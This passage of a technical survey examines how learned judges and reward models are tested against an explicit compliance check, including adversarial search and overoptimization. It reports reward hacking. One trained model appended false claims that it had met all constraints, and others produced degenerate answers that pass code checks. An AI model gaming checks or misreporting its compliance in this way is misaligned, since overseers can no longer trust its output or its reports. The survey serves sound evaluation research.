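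Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating how much the score depends on whether a review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, and its second began with a vowel again and scored the same. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

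For some leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with RATE than with a simple comparison of average scores for long and short responses. Part of the apparent preference for length therefore came from other differences between the responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if the unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute being tested. Corrected typos meet the first condition, but length may not, because adding a health claim tends to lengthen a notice and removing it tends to shorten it. The two rewrites would then differ in length too, and RATE would count the effect of length as part of the effect of the claim. The shop can avoid this by having the rewriter replace the claim with a harmless sentence of the same length.

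RATE reports an average, so it can hide the failures that matter most to the shop. If the judge deducts 2 points for stated claims and nothing for implied ones, an even mix of the two gives an average deduction of 1. The shop should calculate the effect separately for each kind of claim, and still certify both rewrites.

### Searching for disagreements

A near-miss set covers only mistakes that somebody thought of. In an active search, a person or a program keeps changing responses until the judge gives the wrong verdict.

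An early study shows how much such a search can add to an ordinary test. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a small language model to filter out story continuations that injured a character. On ordinary test data, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations. Contractors still found examples that got past it in 20 minutes on average, or 13 minutes with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the researchers trained the filter on several rounds of such examples, the average time rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it. The retrained filter again missed 2 of 2,447 on the ordinary test, so that test couldn't detect the improvement.

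The ordinary test used a very strict cutoff, at which the filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. During the training rounds, contractors succeeded if their example scored below a much looser cutoff, so some of the examples they found might not have passed the strict one.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated the search with a method called Adv-RM. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target judge scores above a typical response and a second judge scores very low. Human raters compared 50 of the resulting pairs for each target judge and confirmed that it had preferred the worse response in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. An older method that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in 13%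 to 20% of cases. Most of the responses that fooled one judge did not fool the others.

Adv-RM uses a second judge because most developers have no explicit check to compare the first one against. If both judges overrate a response, the search misses it. The shop can use *f* in place of the second judge and search for notices that the judge accepts and *f* rejects. Some of these disagreements will come from mistakes in *f*, such as a price format that its code can't parse, so a person should check each one before counting it against the judge.

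Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for a judge's errors without using a second judge. They start with one model trained to write good responses and another trained to write bad ones, and use the judge's scores to steer each towards responses it misjudges. Retraining on these failures generally made the judge less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelling, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

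*PENUMBRA* (Rhodes, 2026) combines active search with near-misses. It looks for small edits that change whether a response obeys a professional rule, such as a ban on selectively omitting material information. Two language models judge whether the response obeys the rule. The search starts from a response on which they agree, changes a few words, and then allows larger edits until their combined verdict changes. It keeps the versions immediately before and after that change.

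The search found 144 pairs covering 47 of a financial adviser's 60 rules. The two responses in a pair differed by a median of 14 words, compared with 378 when Rhodes asked a model directly for one compliant and one violating response. In one pair, both responses describe the risks facing a company, but only the compliant one mentions its customer concentration. In 78 pairs, both referees passed one response and failed the other. In the remaining 66, they disagreed about at least one response.

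A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed 3 of the 78 violations in the closely matched pairs and none of the 49 in pairs written by direct request. Chance could easily produce that difference (*p* = 0.28), so the results don't support Rhodes's expectation that violations close to the boundary would be harder to catch. The samples are small, though, so a moderate difference remains possible.

The difference was much larger for the compliant versions. Claude Opus 4.6 called 41% of them violations in the closely matched pairs, compared with 2% in the others. No person checked the referees' labels, so some of these verdicts may be correct and others may be false fails. The search also told the editing model to soften a fault without removing it, which would produce debatable cases. The shop may therefore learn more from near-misses about false fails and unclear rules than about missed violations,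 at least with a strong prompted model. A scalar judge trained on pairs could behave differently.

### Training on edited pairs

Training on edited pairs can also improve a judge. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use both families of edits in a training method called Crome. A language model lists the attributes that should determine a response's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the response to improve or worsen one of them. The better version gets the label "chosen".

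Crome's neutral pairs teach the judge what to ignore. The main kind puts two responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them as tied. For the shop, this could mean presenting two tea notices as answers to a request for a refund letter, so that neither charm nor length earns a higher score. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ the Bradley–Terry curve, the penalty for a tied pair is

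$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 at a difference of 2. Training uses the original preference pairs together with the edited pairs that an ordinary judge gets wrong or is unsure about.

Bradley–Terry judges based on Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, reached 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% with Crome. On the safety part, Crome scored 84.1% and RRM 73.1%, but Crome was about 3 points worse on difficult chat questions. A version that compares two responses directly, instead of scoring each one separately, improved from 82.5% with RRM to 87.8% with Crome.

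The researchers also tested Crome on reWordBench, which applies 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change to test cases. The version of Crome that compares responses directly beat RRM on 21 of them, although Crome was never explicitly trained on those changes. Its accuracy still fell by about 20% from the unaltered benchmark, compared with about 22% for RRM, so the judge remained quite sensitive to irrelevant changes. These benchmarks measure general preferences, so the results don't show how well Crome would teach a judge to agree with *f*.

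Every version trained with neutral pairs did better than one trained only on the quality edits. The best results on reWordBench came from another kind of neutral pair, in which a model rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one and labels the two as tied. The shop could remove the health claim from a rejected notice and label the repaired version as tied with the compliant one. It could use *f* to certify the repair, while Srivastava and colleagues had to rely on a language model to keep the content equal.

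Edited pairs weaken the theory behind Bradley–Terry training because they break the independence assumption in Pukdee and colleagues' formula for the learned score. Labels from *f* are still consistent, so some score fits them, but the formula no longer describes which score the judge learns. If the data compare each notice only with its own edits, nothing links different notices, and adding a constant to all the scores in one group doesn't change the fit. Mixing in ordinary pairs that compare different notices, as Crome does, restores those links.

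Rhodes warns that pairs of very similar texts can also make training unstable in direct preference optimisation, which trains the responding model on pairs without a separate judge, because the model represents the two texts almost identically. The usual remedy is to drop such pairs, which would eliminate the whole PENUMBRA dataset. Rhodes hasn't yet trained a model on the pairs, so the size of the problem is unknown. A scalar judge may have a related difficulty, for example with two texts whose word counts fall just either side of a limit.

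Edits can also introduce new shortcuts. In the 78 PENUMBRA pairs with clear labels, the violating version is longer 76% of the time, so a judge could get about three-quarters of them right by preferring the shorter text. Rhodes recommends balancing the lengths before training. More pairs aren't always better either. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results by adding about 1,000 responses from their search to the training data. Adding more made the model they trained with the judge worse, possibly because the responses were too alike.

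The shop must keep its test edits out of training. If it trains on the swap between "teapot" and "stomach" and then tests on the same swap in other notices, the judge can pass by learning to reject the word "stomach". All versions of a notice should be either in training or in the test, and some kinds of edit should appear only in the test. Ideally, someone who wrote none of the training edits would write these test-only edits.

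### When a search finds nothing

After two rounds of retraining, the search by Bukharin and colleagues no longer succeeded against their judge, but a different or more intensive search still might. In the story experiment, the contractors tended to find borderline injuries, especially against the retrained filters. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant ones, partly because they tried different approaches.

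A random sample of violations can put an upper limit on the false-pass rate, because it represents the violations that occur in use. Failed attempts to fool the judge can't set that limit, since nobody knows how they relate to the notices it will check. Successful attempts don't measure the rate either. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors needed only minutes to find failures in a filter that missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 injurious continuations on ordinary data. Near-miss sets can't establish the rate for the same reason, and Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets can show that a boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is correct.

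The shop should therefore report who searched, for how long, with what tools, and how many notices they tried, along with the result. It can also test the search by first running it on a judge with a known fault, such as one trained to prefer the shorter notice. If the search misses that fault, then finding no faults in the real judge is only weak evidence that the real judge is sound.

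## What happens when outputs are selected or trained against the judge

Using a judge to pick or reward responses finds the judge's mistakes, just as a deliberate search for disagreements does, because the responses it overrates get picked or rewarded.

Suppose 20% of the shop's drafts break a constraint. The judge scores most of these below every compliant draft, but it scores a few, amounting to 1% of all drafts, above every compliant one. The judge then orders 95% of pairs of a compliant and a non-compliant draft correctly. If the shop takes the top-scored of *N* independent drafts, the chance that it gets a violation is

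$$1 - 0.99^N + 0.19^N.$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one draft is an overrated violation, and the last gives the chance that all the drafts are ordinary violations. The total chance of selecting a violation is 20% for a single draft and about 4% for the best of three, so a little selection helps. But it rises to 15% for the best of 16 and 63% for the best of 100. With 23 or more drafts, the shop would do better to pick one at random. Selecting with *f* avoids this problem, since 16 drafts almost always include a compliant one.

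The rise is smaller if the overrated violations are concentrated on a few prompts. If they occur on only one prompt in ten, and make up 10% of the drafts there, the highest-scored of 100 drafts is nearly always an overrated violation on those prompts, but only about 10% of the time overall.

A test on ordinary drafts would have to be very large to rule this out. To keep violations below 1% when picking the best of 100, the shop needs fewer than about 1 in 10,000 drafts to be violating drafts that the judge overrates. To establish that with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 30,000 random drafts without finding one.

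### A gold scorer and its learned copies

The early experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the closest to the shop's plan. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, so its labels were deterministic, as labels from *f* would be. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized responses against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold scorer.

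The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score by how far the optimized responses have moved from the original model's. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the gain is roughly

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the gold score peaked at the best of 19, it would be back where it started at the best of about 8,100. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to the best of 1,000, and it then predicted results up to the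 best of 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many pairs helped, but repeating the same pairs four times did not. A larger writing model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for diverging from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

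The fall in true score requires proxy errors that are unusually large among the top-scored responses, like the 1% of overrated drafts in the shop's example. Ordinary random error can't explain it. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking a response with a higher proxy score always raises the expected true score, though by less than the proxy score rises. When the noise and the true score vary equally, the expected true score rises half as much. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to optimization producing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

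The gold scorer was a language model from the same family as the proxies, not an explicit rule. The proxies may therefore have shared some of its errors, which would make the results too optimistic for a judge that has to reproduce a word-limit check.

### Later work on the same curve

The problem persists with newer models and more data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any *N* up to 8,192.

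This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves show steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The researchers derive a similar ceiling from a simplified model:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

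Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of the ceiling by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that *K* should grow with log(*pM*), because optimizing harder than the data supports risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

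In their model, each response has an independent score, so a comparison gives no information about other responses. A real judge can generalize from one health claim to another, so the formula isn't a strict limit for the shop. The experiments also used the gold scorer to find the best *N*, which a shop couldn't do after giving up *f*.

Training without a separate judge doesn't avoid the problem either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the writing model directly on preferences. They used GPT-4's choices in place of a gold score. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the decline.

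### Training a new model on a frozen judge

A judge that has trained one model well may still train the next one badly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this with simulated agents in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. An agent and a reward model usually train together. The agent's latest behaviour supplies new comparisons for the reward model, and the reward model's scores are then used to train the agent further. The researchers froze the finished reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch.

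In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated animal learns to run. Training the first agent longer between rounds of comparisons, without collecting more comparisons, improved that agent but made the new agents worse. With the longest training between rounds, most of the compared behaviour was already good, so McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model had little information about the poor behaviour an untrained agent starts with. Similarly, if the shop collects pairs only from a writing model that already produces good notices, the judge may not be able to guide a new model that starts out writing worse ones.

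In a second task, the agent earned reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. The first agents rarely visited the outer room, so the data included little about it, and some reward models gave it high scores by accident. Some new agents trained on a single reward network did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first one, because the accidental high scores partly cancelled out. This is encouraging for using several judges, but averaging will not cancel an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for short notices.

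These tasks were simple, and extra training had no clear effect in the small room-based environments. The problem may also be milder for language models, because they start from fluent text rather than random behaviour. The experiments still show that the performance of a model trained alongside a judge is poor evidence about the judge.

A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a learned reward with a low average error can still lead to high regret. The error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is the true reward lost by a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, divided by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

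If every possible situation and action has a positive probability in the data, a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, the guarantee fails if some bad policy stays within situations and actions that together make up a smaller share of the data than that error. The learned reward can then rate that policy highest while being exactly right everywhere else.

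For example, suppose 0.5% of the drafts in the data promise a cure. A judge could score these just above every compliant draft and score all the others correctly. Its average error would be about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a model that maximized its score would promise a cure in every draft. To rule out every such case, the average error would have to be smaller than the probability of the rarest bad draft, which is tiny because there are so many possible texts.

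This worst-case result shows that a judge with low error *can* lead to high regret, not that a typical one will. In its basic form, it assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures remain possible when training penalizes moving away from the original model.

The formula that Aouad and colleagues use to approximate such penalized training shows how this can happen. It multiplies each response's original probability by exp(β*r*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the judge's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the 1% of drafts that are overrated score 3 points above all the others, they make up 17% of the trained model's output at β = 1 and 80% at β = 2.

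### When the more accurate judge trains the worse model

Recent results for language-model judges show the same gap between accuracy and usefulness. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, which writes a rubric from the prompt alone and then scores each response separately, running code to check constraints such as word counts. The paper compares ReVeR with Rubric-RM, from the OpenRubrics project, and Rubric-ARM, from work by Xu, Liu and colleagues on learning rubrics from preference labels. Both of these judges compare two responses at a time.

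The comparison covers three properties: how often the judge picks the preferred response of a pair, how closely its rubrics match those written by experts, and how well a model trained on its verdicts follows instructions. To measure the third, Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the responses the judge rated best and worst out of eight as a training pair. GRPO used the judge's verdicts on new responses that the model generated as it trained. The last two columns below give strict accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark with constraints that code can check. The model scored 72.1% before this training.

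| Judge | Pair accuracy | Match with expert rubrics (F1) | IFEval after DPO | IFEval after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-8B | 63.9% | 32.2% | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3% | 34.9% | 73.9% | 63.4% |
| ReVeR before reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 46.3% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 38.1% | 76.7% | 76.0% |

Rubric-ARM is more accurate on pairs than Rubric-RM and matches the expert rubrics slightly better. It also produced the better model with DPO, but the model trained against it with GRPO ended almost 9 points below where it started. Testing this judge only on pairs, or only with DPO, the milder form of training, would have missed this drop.

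The GRPO model had learned to add claims that its responses met the constraints. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to have met the constraints, compared with 10 and 1 for the original model. On a second benchmark, it broke 63% of the capitalization constraints, up from 4% before training. In the tea example, the equivalent would be a 75-word notice ending with "All requirements met." The GRPO model's score on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to general questions, still rose from 52.9 to 62.0, though most of that gain disappeared once the scoring controlled for style.

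Much of the damage was in text the model added around its answers. A looser version of the IFEval check, which also accepts a response if it passes without its first line, last line or formatting, raised the score by 12 points. But the strict score is the relevant one for a shop that prints the whole response, because the user receives the added text too.

The last two rows of the table show how training on preferences can make a rubric less faithful. In its reinforcement-learning stage, ReVeR's rubric writer earned a reward only if its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher, so ties earned nothing. A graded quality such as accuracy can usually separate two responses, but a strict requirement that both meet can't. The share of strict rules in the rubrics for instruction-following prompts fell from 66% to 53%, while pair accuracy rose by a point. The lost rules included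 explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

Liu and Wang also had the judges pick the best of 16 responses and compared the results with selection by the benchmark's own checker, which corresponds to *f*. Selecting with the checker improved IFEval accuracy by 14.6 points over a single response. ReVeR achieved 67% of that improvement, and the best competing judge achieved 41%. At this selection strength, the judges were still useful but fell well short of the checker.

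The study includes only one run of each training setup, so the small differences in the table may be noise. Rubric-ARM's collapse is probably not noise, because its model's behaviour changed so much, but another run might not reproduce it.

### Explicit functions can be exploited too

The shop's own *f* also accepts some useless notices. A notice that reads only "$8" passes because it has at most 60 words, states a price and makes no health claim. Nobody would write it by accident, but a model rewarded only by *f* gets no extra reward for writing a better one.

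In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a harder benchmark of constraints that code can check, and trained models using code verdicts as the reward. One 8-billion-parameter model's IFBench accuracy rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the prompt asked for the most profitable price for potted flowers and required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted text. The response just repeated the keywords in bold.

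As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference-trained reward model's score to give a bonus or deduction to responses that met at least some constraints. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but IFBench accuracy was only 30%, so most of the improvement there was lost. The training runs may have differed in length, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured reward hacking across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on code verdicts raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw the request without its constraints. Quality dropped most on word-level constraints, where satisfaction rose most, and the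 responses became much shorter.

Larger models produce such answers too. Three judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's substantive answer to one request an average rating of 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint can rule out the best answer. If every word of a summary must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even an ideal summary will read badly. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on average for prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so meeting new constraints didn't cause the loss there.

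Yoon and colleagues first tried giving a bonus to responses to which the original model assigned a high likelihood given the request alone. This led to another exploit. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their final method, CALIF, gives the bonus only if a response's likelihood falls between the likelihoods of the original model's own answers with and without the constraints, and gives no reward at all above that range. Average satisfaction rose to 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59. A stronger penalty on divergence preserved quality in the smallest model only by preventing almost all of the improvement. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the penalty acted like early stopping.

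A judge might give a bare "$8" a low score, since people comparing notices would reject it. This is an advantage of preference training, because the judge can penalize a notice that satisfies *f* but isn't what the shop wants. It doesn't show how closely the judge matches *f*. The shop can also fix this omission in *f* by requiring the notice to describe the tea, though optimization may then expose another omission.

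### A test under optimization

The shop can test for all of this by optimizing against the judge before relying on it. It should use the method and optimization strength it plans to use, then go somewhat further to see how much more optimization it can apply before compliance falls. If it plans to pick the best of 16 drafts, it could test up to the best of 64. If it plans to train a model, it should do a trial run with the same algorithm, penalty and number of steps.

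For best-of-N sampling, one pool of drafts per prompt is enough to draw the whole curve. Suppose the shop writes *S* drafts and ranks them by the judge's score from lowest to highest, with no ties. If *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the draft at rank *i* passes and 0 when it fails, the expected pass rate for the best of *N* is

$$\sum_{i=N}^{S} f_i \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that draft *i* has the highest score in a random set of *N* drafts from the pool. Gao and colleagues use an estimator like this, as do Aouad and colleagues. The estimator also reduces labelling, because low-ranked drafts hardly ever have the highest score in a set. With 400 drafts and *N* = 16, the highest-scoring draft in the set is one of the pool's top 100 about 99% of the time, so people need to check only those 100 for health claims.

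For training, the shop saves the model at regular intervals and has each version write notices for prompts not used in training. A judge can work for one starting model and fail for another, so the shop should repeat the run from any other model it might use, and with more than one random seed.

The shop then plots the judge's average score and the share of outputs that pass *f* against *N* or the number of training steps. If both rise throughout the intended range, the judge passes this part of the test. If the judge's score keeps rising while the pass rate levels off, further optimization doesn't improve compliance. If the pass rate starts to fall, the judge is no longer a usable substitute beyond that point. A third curve, showing the pass rate when outputs are selected by *f* itself, shows how much compliance is lost by selecting with the judge instead.

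As in the held-out test, the shop should report the pass rate separately for each constraint. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote each notice should also rate whether it would help sell the tea. Without that rating, a model that had learned to write "$8" would look perfect.

As before, the shop needs about 300 notices without a violation to conclude that the violation rate is below 1%, but here the notices must come from different prompts. If it uses the curve to choose the stopping point, it needs new prompts to confirm the result.

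If the test fails, the shop can label the optimized outputs with *f*, add them to the training data and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimization into *k* rounds, with a new proxy each time, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k* if α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up. They didn't test this calculation, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

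The shop has to repeat the test after every retraining, because a new judge has new errors and a new writing model may trigger different ones. It therefore has to keep *f* but can run it far less often. Checking 300 notices at each of ten points in a run takes 3,000 evaluations, about 1% of the 320,000 responses in one pass through the medical prompts used by Gunjal and colleagues.

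## Code checks, judges that read the rubric, and combinations of the two

The shop has to keep *f* to test its judge, so it could also use *f*, or something close to it, in place of the judge. Code can enforce A (the word limit) and most of B (the price), and a language model can answer the single question in C (no health claim). Several systems divide the work this way, differing mainly in who writes the code, what the model reads and how they combine the separate answers into one verdict.

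### Code where code can decide, a model for the rest

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, which keeps a preference-trained judge and corrects it with code. A language model reads the prompt and decides which checks apply. One check compares the facts claimed in two responses. The other extracts the constraints on length, format and keywords, writes a Python function for each, and rewrites any function that crashes. RewardAgent then calculates the share of these constraints that the response meets and adds it to the judge's score.

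The researchers tested RewardAgent on 444 pairs in which one response met every constraint and the other broke at least one. Six preference-trained scalar judges ordered 72% to 87% of pairs correctly when the worse response broke three or more constraints, but only 54% to 60% when it broke just one. RewardAgent, with GPT-4o mini writing the code, ordered 78% of the single-violation pairs correctly. When the researchers replaced the constraint-checking code with a direct score from the same language model, RewardAgent's accuracy over all the pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. The gain therefore came from running code, and adding a second model's score helped little.

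RewardAgent also produced better training data than the judge alone. Peng and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses per prompt, then trained it on the best and worst of each set. Its IFEval accuracy reached 58.2% when RewardAgent picked the responses and 52.7% when the judge alone picked them. But the constraint check covers only what code can verify, so the judge would still have to assess the health claim.

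*VerIF* checks constraints with code and a reasoning model instead of a preference-trained judge. It treats length, format and keyword constraints as "hard" and everything else, such as style and content, as "soft". Code written in advance checks the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, the reasoning model, checks whether the response meets all the soft ones. The code and the model each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints are soft.

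The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, TULU 3 SFT, with several versions of the verifier. The figures are percentages on three instruction-following benchmarks.

| Verifier used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF (third turn) | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
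| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, a distilled 7B verifier for soft | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70.0 |

Checking only what code can check left the model 4 points worse on CFBench than before training, so a shop that enforced A and B but ignored C could end up with more health claims than it started with. Using QwQ-32B for every check lowered scores by only 2 to 3 points. That version earned higher rewards during training than the full method but produced a worse model, possibly because a model is easier to exploit than code. Leaving the hard constraints unchecked scored one point higher on CFBench than the full method, but that difference could easily be noise.

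QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs to check the soft constraints for each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. To reduce this, the team had QwQ-32B judge about 130,000 responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller verifier took 120 seconds on one GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time, and kept most of the benefit. It learned from verdicts on single responses, so developers who want a smaller judge for C can train one without preference pairs.

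### Requirements as a logical formula

NSVIF, a system by Su and colleagues, turns an instruction into a logical formula. It treats checking as a constraint-satisfaction problem, which asks whether a set of values makes every part of a formula true. A language model lists the constraints and writes the formula. It then decides whether code or a model should check each constraint, and writes either a Python function or a short question for the model. If a function still fails after three repairs, a model checks that constraint instead. The logic solver Z3 then combines the answers.

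For the tea notice, the formula is "A and B and C", so the solver adds nothing. The solver helps with a rule like "if the notice mentions a discount, it must say when the discount ends, unless it is for members only", because a model might check each part correctly and still combine them wrongly.

The test set has 820 responses to writing instructions, of which 391 met every requirement and 429 did not. All the methods below used GPT-4.1.

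| Method | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with two examples | 347 | 2 | 69.1% |
| Judge with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 67.1% |
| Three roles that debate the verdict | 117 | 60 | 78.9% |
| Formula and solver, with a model checking every constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.0% |
| Formula and solver, with code where possible | 23 | 18 | 94.8% |

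The prompted judge accepted 81% of the responses it should have rejected. A better prompt corrected most of these errors, but the judge then rejected 44% of the good responses. Splitting the instruction into constraints produced fewer errors of both kinds than the debate did, and code checks reduced both error rates further, to about 5% each.

In all 23 remaining false passes, GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checking program, so the program checked a version that happened to comply. A shop can avoid this by having ordinary software pass the notice to the checks instead. Of the 18 false fails, 12 came from a model's answers about meaning, 4 from code that never worked and had to be replaced by a model's answer, 1 from a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, and 1 from altered text.

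These results probably overstate how well the method would do on C. The only questions of meaning in the test were about topic and tone, which the researchers chose because people disagree about them least. The pipeline also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the simple prompted judge. The shop has an easier task than NSVIF, which has to handle instructions it has never seen. The shop's three constraints are the same for every notice, so a person can audit the code once and reuse it.

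Explicit checks also identify what needs fixing. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When the model received feedback from NSVIF on which constraint it had broken and how, it followed all nine in fewer than five attempts. When it learned only that it had failed, it still failed three of them after 15 attempts. A preference-trained judge's score would give the model no more guidance than being told only that it had failed.

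### Programs that a model writes in advance

Code might also be able to judge qualities that seem to need a reader. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs, each scoring responses by one of ten criteria. They used 500 labelled pairs to set how large a score difference each program needs before it votes, and to discard the weak programs. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each remaining program is, partly from how often it agrees with the others, and combines the votes.

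Committees of fewer than 20 programs agreed with preference labels on 78.1% of pairs, averaged over five datasets. They were about as accurate as OLMo-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model used as a judge, and ran 47 times as fast. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7%. Writing the 80 programs cost about $7, while labelling 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 cost an estimated $364.

These figures measure agreement with preferences, so they don't show whether such programs could enforce C. The paper's example program for logical coherence measures, among other things, how similar the vocabulary is in different parts of the response. Coherent writing often has similar vocabulary throughout, but so does repetitive writing. Such a program relies on a shortcut, but its advantage over a neural judge is that the shop can find the shortcut by reading the code, and change it.

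Changing the programs' code doesn't always work as intended, though. Huang and colleagues asked a coding agent to make the programs less sensitive to irrelevant features, and it removed the bonuses for lists, bullets and headings. Adding rich formatting to one response then changed the verdict in 13.7% of cases, down from 23.1%. But the formatted response won in 53.3% of cases, up from 48.9%.

The researchers got better results by sending the committee's low-confidence pairs to a language model. With OLMo-3-7B as the second judge, accuracy was 82.2%, and judging was about twice as fast as with the language model alone. The shop would need to adapt this arrangement, because a program that accepts a health claim with high confidence would never send it to the language model. Since false passes do more harm than false fails, a program should be able to reject a notice on its own, but approving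 one should require a second check.

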